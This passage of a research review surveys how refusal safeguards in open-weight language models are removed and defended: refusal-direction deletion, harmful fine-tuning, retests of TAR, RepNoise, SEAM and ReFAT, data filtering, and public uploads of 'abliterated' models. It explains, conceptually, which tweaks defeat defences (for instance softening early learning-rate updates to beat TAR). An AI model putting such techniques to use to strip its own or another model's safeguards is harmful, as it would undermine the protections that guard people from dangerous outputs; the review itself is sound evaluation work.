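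The ranking comes from INSEP's developers, who also designed the composite score. They ran the other defences mostly with their published settings, which may not suit every model. Truong had tuned refusal aliases separately for each model. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 versions of several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, the best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers, from 0.416 to 0.743 for aliases and from 0.607 to 0.730 for ART. INSEP had scored 0.864 without tuning, so tuning the rivals reduced its lead over the best of them on this model from 0.26 to about 0.10. INSEP was also the only defence in the main comparison with a term designed specifically to resist agreeable openings, but leaving out that attack hardly changes its average lead.

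Making the activations overlap explains only part of INSEP's advantage. The team retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without the separability term and with randomly chosen requests, leaving only the terms for refusal and ordinary behaviour. This version had a composite score of 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method and 0.471 for no defence, so more than half of the improvement came from the other terms. The overlap mattered most against plain direction removal, where the harm score was 0.430 without it and 0.052 with it. When the team instead dropped the term for helpful answers, the models had very low harm scores but often refused needlessly or wrote nonsense.

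### Conflicting results for ReFAT

ReFAT did well in tests by Yu and colleagues, but in a comparison by Brugere and colleagues, models defended with it had a higher average harm score than undefended models. The comparison did not include Llama-3-8B, but both teams tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. ReFAT lowered the attack success rate from 85.6% to 21.1% in Yu and colleagues' tests of Mistral, but Brugere and colleagues found that it lowered the harm score after plain removal only from 0.720 to 0.588.

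One likely reason is that the attacks were different. Yu and colleagues' attack deleted a separate direction at each layer, which is close to what ReFAT does during training. The plain removal attack in the later comparison deleted the same direction at every layer. Xie and colleagues also attacked with a single direction, and their results suggest that the difference matters. When DeepRefusal used one fixed direction in training, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0.2%. The rate was 75.8% when they recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and 77.4% when they used a separate direction for each layer. They found that recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

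Yu and colleagues' attack may also have been weaker than Xie and colleagues'. It succeeded on 53.3% of requests against the undefended Llama-3-8B, compared with 92.5% for Xie and colleagues, although the two teams used different requests and judges.

The ReFAT models in the comparison were also easier to jailbreak without any edit to their weights, so the attack can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, supplying an agreeable opening produced a harm score of 0.101 with no defence and 0.528 with ReFAT. The fine-tuning itself seems to have weakened refusal. Brugere and colleagues had no public code, so they rebuilt ReFAT from the paper and trained it on different data. Trying 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5-7B raised ReFAT's composite score only from 0.291 to 0.398, still below the undefended model, so the main cause is probably not poor settings and may be the different data.

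The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the models that Yu and colleagues trained, but stronger evidence that ReFAT's protection is unreliable with other models and training data. Together with Xie and colleagues' results, it also suggests that a defence can do well against the exact operation used in its training and still fail against a close variant.

### Attacks outside the comparison

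In the main comparison, the attackers estimated the direction from largely the same public collections of requests that INSEP had trained on, which favours the defence. To check this, Brugere and colleagues attacked Llama-3.2-1B using requests from another collection. The defended model's harm score was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

INSEP was less effective when the attacker could also estimate the direction at other positions in the prompt. The strongest attack on the same model then reached a harm score of 0.328, compared with 0.795 with no defence. A version of INSEP trained to cover the last five positions reduced the score to 0.133, but needed more than three times as many training steps.

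Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against attackers who use gradients to search the defended model for a new direction. Wollschläger and colleagues ran this kind of search on ordinary models. It looks for any direction whose deletion ends refusals, so it doesn't need the harmful and harmless averages to differ. INSEP might still resist it if refusal no longer depends on any one direction, but the team deleted only two directions, which is too few to show that.

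The comparison also left out optimisation-based edits like the one Young tested. Young points out that defences built around estimating a direction may lose their value if attackers switch to methods that don't need one.

The ranking did not cover retraining either, but Brugere and colleagues tried it briefly on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the model had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. None of the other six defences brought the score below 0.705.

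## Independent retests of the defences

Several groups have attacked finished defences developed by others. Most of these defences were much less effective than in their developers' tests, though some of the retests have flaws.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024. RepNoise is meant to turn a model's activations on harmful text into noise, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. The group checked its methods with the developers of both defences. One member, Peter Henderson, had led the early work on self-destructing models.

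### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues attacked the developers' released models using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack both teams had set out to block. For RepNoise, they first used the developers' own code, settings, data and harm classifier, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

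The published results fell within the range of the five runs. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful attack run left the defended model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

The same thing happened with TAR. The test was the multiple-choice exam on biosecurity, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scores about 70%. The developers had reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%.

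An attacker can discard failed runs, so a defence that stops four runs out of five only multiplies the average number of runs needed for one success by five.

These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, and TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had also seen results vary from run to run at that length. The retest does not contradict their results at 500 steps, so the two teams disagree less than it seems. The developers' claim has also become more modest. Qi and colleagues cite a claim of resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but in their published abstract Tamirisa and colleagues write "hundreds of steps".

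### Software, training schedules and prompts

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own software. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise no longer gave any clear protection.

Part of the reason may be an error in the RepNoise code. Software often adds filler tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch are the same length. The original attack trained the model to predict the filler and the question as well as the harmful answer. If an example has 20 question tokens, 40 answer tokens and 40 filler tokens, only 40% of the predictions teach the model what the attacker wants.

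Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise harm test appeared in the data the developers used to train the defence and carry out the attack. It is unclear whether this favoured the defence or the attack, because the developers used the overlapping questions for both.

In the attacks on TAR that often failed, the gradients were extremely large for the first few steps and the prediction error rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients damaged the model by changing its weights too much at once. When they changed the learning-rate schedule to make the first updates smaller, most of the spike in error disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR may therefore depend largely on making the start of training unstable, which attackers can avoid with ordinary techniques.

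Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that TAR largely failed when an attacker trained only a small set of added weights, but their average across attacks made this easy to overlook. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the average covered 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same text and only two trained a small set of added weights. If, for example, 26 attacks left the exam score at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 31%. The defence would look strong, but an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work.

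The way researchers ask the questions can affect a model's score even before an attack. The standard exam procedure compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D as its first token and takes the highest as its answer. The first TAR model its developers released scored no better than chance this way. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, let it answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify the option it chose. Its score rose above 45%, so the defence had left some knowledge in the model that the standard procedure didn't detect.

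An updated TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it was too cautious with harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR lowered scores on a wider range of ordinary tasks than the developers had tested, and that the defended model answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

### Knowledge that returns without being taught

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues proposed checking this by training the model on unrelated text. If the information is gone, this training can't bring it back, because the text doesn't contain it.

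Both defences failed the check. RepNoise models largely regained the ability to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model largely regained its exam score after training on the harmless text that the defence was supposed to let it learn from. The information must have remained in the weights in an easily recoverable form. This fits the developers' finding that the main RepNoise model's activations could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless text almost as well as before.

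One of the two sets of harmless examples that Qi and colleagues used against RepNoise taught the model to be unusually obedient. Earlier researchers had chosen the other set from a large collection because such examples tend to weaken safeguards. A different 100 harmless examples might not have the same effect.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, use well-tested training software, and design attacks that target their defence's weak points. They also want developers to state exactly which changes to the weights a defence should withstand. They cite burglary ratings for safes as an example to follow. One grade certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

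### A search for the strongest attack

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in 2026, follows much of this advice. It applies nine attacks to each model. Five fine-tune the model on harmful data, varying how the weights are changed or how the data is presented, and a sixth uses harmful data in another language. Two use only harmless data, to imitate accidental damage to the safeguards. The ninth alters the numbers that represent the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

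Hossain and colleagues used software to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. They then kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost general knowledge. They measured harm on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

The 21 models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers had released. For every model, at least one attack produced a harm score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the harm score averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A smaller test included larger models, which were no safer. In that test, one form of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

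Of the five defended models, the TAR model did best.

| Measure | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Released TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge score before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |
| Harm after the worst attack | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average harm after malicious attacks, according to a second judge | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Average refusal rate after malicious attacks | 0.10 | 0.38 |

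TAR lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12, but judging by the average refusal rate, it appears to have made refusals more durable, so an attacker would have to search harder for an attack that works. It also greatly reduced the model's ability. Some of that loss came from formatting, because the TAR model often answered without the letter that the exam required. But when a language model regraded the answers and accepted any format, the score rose only to 0.24.

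TAR's loss of ability also makes the harm scores harder to interpret. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could pass with a score of about 0.16, while an attacked undefended model needed about 0.41. A model that knows less tends to give vaguer harmful answers, which lowers its harm score even if it refuses no more often. Hossain and colleagues found this in the smallest Qwen3 models. They also compare TAR's loss of ability with the published figures for its biosecurity version. If they tested that version, they were measuring general refusal in a model trained to withhold specialised knowledge.

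Not all of the other released models' failures contradict their developers' findings. ReFAT's developers, for example, had tested it against jailbreak prompts and direction removal, but not retraining. The results show that protection against one kind of tampering may not extend to another.

### Defences tuned against a known attack

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

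These results may make some of the methods look worse than they are, since the team used the default settings from the original papers. In CTRL's case, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the damage probably came from the data or the training settings.

To give the defences a better chance, the team tuned two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack. The attack lasted at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. Tuning helped in some cases. Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

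Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harm score of at least 0.82. The weakened attack resembles what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful examples. It is unlike a deliberate attack on an open-weight model, because the attacker would have no reason to dilute the data or stop early.

### Direction removal against defences built for retraining

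TamperBench includes no attack that deletes a refusal direction, but Kuo and colleagues tested one on TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make a model stop working when someone trains it to be harmful. Deleting a direction requires no training, so it does not trigger this failure.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered after direction removal, for three public sets of requests. The revised version of the paper still gives two different sets of figures for TAR.

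| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR, main results | TAR, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85 | 73 | 26 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 97 | 96 | 62 | 68 |
| HarmBench | 97 | 93 | 33 | 77 |

Before removal, the SEAM model had answered at most 2% of the requests in any set. SEAM therefore offered almost no protection on two of the three sets and only a little on the other. TAR did better, but it is uncertain by how much. On HarmBench, the appendix gives a higher success rate with five randomly chosen edits (52%) than the main results give with all 96 (33%). The two figures can't describe the same experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

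The paper's figures for other models conflict too. For the smallest Llama model with SEAM, three tables give success rates of 23%, 38% and 43% on BeaverTails.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as unlocked if any of up to 96 edited models answered it, as they did when testing their own defence, ART. On the SEAM model, a single randomly chosen edit unlocked an average of 4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 96% for the full set of edits. A carefully chosen edit would do better than a random one, but the table does not show how well any single edited model would work.

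Trying so many edits also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, and the errors were independent, 96 edits would appear to unlock about 62% of requests (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). The real error rate was probably much lower. On the smallest TAR model, 48 edits unlocked only 9% of AdvBench requests. Even if those were all false alarms, the error rate would be about 0.2% per edit, or about 17% of requests after 96 edits. Judging errors may inflate the results somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain SEAM's failure.

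A more serious limitation is that Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves. Their version of TAR simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original used 64. They also trained SEAM on different data than its developers used. The developers' own models might have done better or worse.

In a separate experiment, the same team compared five defences against retraining on data that was 10% harmful. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests with no defence, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM, 71.8% with Booster, 56.8% with Vaccine, and 50.4% with TAR. This experiment used a different judge, and TAR's advantage against direction removal was much smaller. Removal succeeded on 83% of requests with TAR, 98% with SEAM and 99% with no defence.

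*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and found that direction removal and manipulated prompts substantially increased harmful replies. Zhang's *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that a model protected with TAR resisted retraining better than an unprotected one but remained vulnerable.

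### Claimed and confirmed durability

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when outsiders test them, the best defences last for only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

The comparison mixes training examples with training steps, which may make the gap look wider than it is. A step usually covers several examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps, so a claim of 10,000 examples and a finding of 300 steps could describe the same durability. With 8 per step, they take 1,250. But the difference in units can't explain why the original RepNoise and TAR attacks succeeded when Qi and colleagues simply reran them.

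One reason for the remaining gap is that developers must choose from an enormous range of test attacks, and they naturally include the ones they had in mind when they designed the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues were careful to say that TAR was robust under the tests they considered, but readers can easily take such a result as a general guarantee. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about tests that only vary the prompt. Such tests can reveal harmful behaviour but give only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave.

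Fixed settings add to the problem, because a defence can make one learning rate useless without affecting another, and an attacker can look for one that works. A search like the one in TamperBench is closer to what an attacker would do, but it is slightly biased because it reports the highest of up to 40 scores, some of which will be high by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain why all 21 models scored above 0.74.

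Developers may also overlook the damage that a defence does to a model, because they measure ordinary ability with only a few tests. TAR's developers reported a loss of general knowledge, but TamperBench found a much larger loss with a harder exam. SEAM did less damage than TAR in tests by Kuo and colleagues, where the undefended Llama model scored 68.0% on general knowledge, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%.

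Retests can also underestimate a defence, because outsiders who rebuild it may train it badly or on unsuitable data. The strongest evidence comes from attacks on models that the defence's developers released, as in the work of Qi and colleagues and the first part of TamperBench.

### The value of a higher cost

A defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases, and they count protection against accidents as progress. There have been some modest gains of this second kind. CRL, one of the released defences in TamperBench, reduced average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made no difference to malicious attacks.

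Whether a higher cost would deter a deliberate attacker depends on how high it is. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $30 and succeeds one time in five, an attacker can expect to spend $150 per success, which might put off someone who is just curious but not a determined group. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than computing, especially for specialised knowledge, but Casper and colleagues consider this unclear.

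How much a defence weakens the model for ordinary users also matters. An attacker needs to break a model only once and can then share the modified copy, but everyone who uses the defended model has to accept its weaker performance. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 20 percentage points in one retest and 27 in another.

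## Training experiments that leave dangerous knowledge out

The defences described so far try to stop people from extracting dangerous material that a model has already learned. Developers can instead keep that material out of the training data. Deleting the refusal direction might then stop the model from refusing, but its answers about the omitted material would be vague or wrong. Similarly, removing refusals made no difference to the smallest programming model that Carleo and colleagues tested, because it often lacked the skill for the task.

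An attacker who wants to make such a model dangerous has to teach it the knowledge that was left out of its training. This takes suitable data and computing power, though researchers disagree about how much.

### Filtering biology text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

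The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for technical terms from a list that another language model had compiled. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then screened the rest for documents harmless enough to keep. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

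The team measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice exam on biosecurity. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

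O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred. Filtering was the most resistant defence against every tampering attack except one on the model's activations. That attack worked on the multiple-choice test but not on the one with hidden options.

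The team also trained the models on unrelated encyclopedia text. This kind of training had brought back the supposedly deleted knowledge in RepNoise and TAR models, and it quickly defeated circuit breakers in this study. It did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

A user can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. This is less reassuring for more capable models, which might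 combine many passages into a workable plan.

Teaching a model false information worked less well than leaving information out. The team added deliberately wrong biology texts to the training data and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Some of these texts raised the model's exam scores, perhaps by making it more familiar with the subject.

### The cost of putting knowledge back

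O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. They expect data to be the main obstacle for attackers, because creating the biosecurity exam and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000. But the documents they removed came from public collections, so an attacker could find them with a similar filter. The team withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

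Two other studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, because a model can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents. An early language model, for instance, picked up some French from quotations in English web pages. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance.

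In Rathi and Radford's medical test, models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This result counts against a possible objection to filtering, that a model has to understand a subject to recognise which requests to refuse.

The factor of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from data with the medical text removed, but an attacker would train on medical text directly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much of that text an attacker would need. They also tested a method that suppresses medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method adds one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter removed.

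The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show how much higher the prediction error on correct exam answers was than in an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring the model's error on such papers down to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens to recover |
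|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

By this measure, training on about one novel's worth of text undid document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 3,000 times as much text without defeating their filter. The results probably differ mainly because the teams measured different things. Medical papers share a style and vocabulary that a model can pick up quickly, so its average error can fall before it has learned many medical facts. Picking up style and vocabulary helps less on an exam about specific facts. The models and filters also differed, and neither test shows how much training would restore a genuinely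 dangerous ability.

Recovering the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Document filtering did not become more durable in larger models; undoing it took 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model and 0.10 million in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so stronger suppression does not explain the growing advantage.

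Developers of models that read DNA or protein sequences also rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

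### Skills that overlap with useful ones

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, applied filtering to a much larger model and to a skill, hacking, instead of a body of facts. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased its later training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. For the public release, it removed both and kept general programming tasks.

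Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received a program's source code and a hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a version trained without the filtering succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released model on 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 33.3%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

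A persistent attacker could make up some of the difference with more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, an 81% success rate in three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and five attempts would be enough to pass 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so catching up would probably take more attempts, and the attacker might never complete some tasks.

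The effect may be small partly because Moonshot filtered late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming is probably a larger obstacle. A biology experiment's result may appear in only a few papers, which a filter can remove. Hacking also depends on general skills, such as working out how a program handles unexpected input, which a model can learn from almost any debugging exercise. Defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code, so the prompt contained much of what the model needed, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts.

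In the medical experiments, document filtering raised the error on questions in biology, which overlaps with medicine, by about a third as much as on medical questions, but hardly affected general subjects. A filter broad enough to remove everything useful for hacking might similarly make a model worse at programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security. They also ask whether models can learn dangerous skills from data that a filter correctly classes as harmless.

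Filtering may also do little to change a model's tendencies, as opposed to its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

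AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim only requires staying behind the best existing models, so a model could meet it and still be very capable. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, already scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the same test, at 85.7%. The comparison also doesn't show how much further training on security tasks it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points.

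### Testing the worst case before release

For gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out what they could then do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They had in mind an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

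The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking challenges with a command line. Testing only the released version can be misleading. For example, on one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%.

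OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had rated below "High" risk, the level at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

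The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model of the time in biology, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so their worst-case capabilities were probably closer to those of gpt-oss than their scores were.

Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the retrained model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

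The same study found little benefit from halving some of gpt-oss's biology data. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving the text on a subject may leave most of the facts in the training data, because the same fact often appears in many documents. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could gain more by training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed entirely.

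OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. That conclusion depended partly on which other models were available in August 2025. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

In July 2026, British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 24% (TechInformed). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation. But the agencies tested it before Moonshot released the weights,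 so they did not measure a worst case of the kind OpenAI measured.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 could often turn partial access into a complete attack and solved challenges that involved breaking into several linked computers. These are the kinds of multi-step tasks that gpt-oss had failed in OpenAI's tests, although the two sets of tests differ.

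K3.1 Pro then did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own test, even after filtering. It has also nearly caught up with closed models in general ability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Weak general skills were the main limit on gpt-oss's hacking ability, so its 2025 results are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with today's open-weight models.

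OpenAI's researchers warned that risk could build up gradually if developers compared each release only with existing models. If every new open-weight model scored three points higher than the best one before it, each developer could call the increase small, yet ten releases would add 30 points. The researchers therefore recommended that developers also judge a model's absolute risk, whatever else is available.

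## Observations of modified models in public use

People who remove a model's refusals often upload the modified model for others to download. Many of these uploads are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, where researchers and journalists can count them. They know much less about who uses the models and for what, because a downloaded model runs on the user's computer, where its developer can't monitor it.

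### Counting the uploads

The totals depend on what each count includes. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the number of models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for a longer list of words, including "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a safeguard. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced models built from other unsafeguarded models or from training data without refusals. They also counted pretrained models that never had safeguards. The total in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) includes modified models, copies, merged models and some harmful datasets. A language model sorted these uploads, and nobody checked its accuracy.

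| Count | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Published October 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

The totals can't be compared to show a trend, because each count used a different method. They also overstate the number of distinct models. Of the uploads that 10a Labs found, only 3,471 were original modified models, and 8,164 were compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

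Counts from a single source are better evidence of growth. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A free tool that automated the removal of refusals appeared in late 2025. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Other or unidentified methods produced the remaining 150 or so a month, which is still more than the earlier total of 89, so the tool may not explain the whole increase.

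A model's label doesn't prove that it will comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on such requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. But a model that complies may not do the task well, and 41% of the uploads that 10a Labs counted had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models of that size run on a laptop and are much less capable than the largest open-weight models.

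Modified versions of the largest models also appear quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version. Such advertisements show how soon people try to remove refusals from a new model, but not whether they succeed. The same person admitted that a modified version of GLM-5.3, a large model from Z.ai, still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

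### Paid access

Few people have the hardware to run very large models, but paid access removes much of that obstacle. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a Californian start-up began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals on 31 August 2026. Z.ai had released the original that month. The start-up told Wright that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also claims that the edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, although tests of other abliterated models have found side effects.

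10a Labs describes an earlier company that commissioned a modified version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and sold access to it. Other people then uploaded 73 repackaged copies. Still, hosted access seems to have been uncommon until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked at a large service that resells access to 529 models and found only one uncensored model among them.

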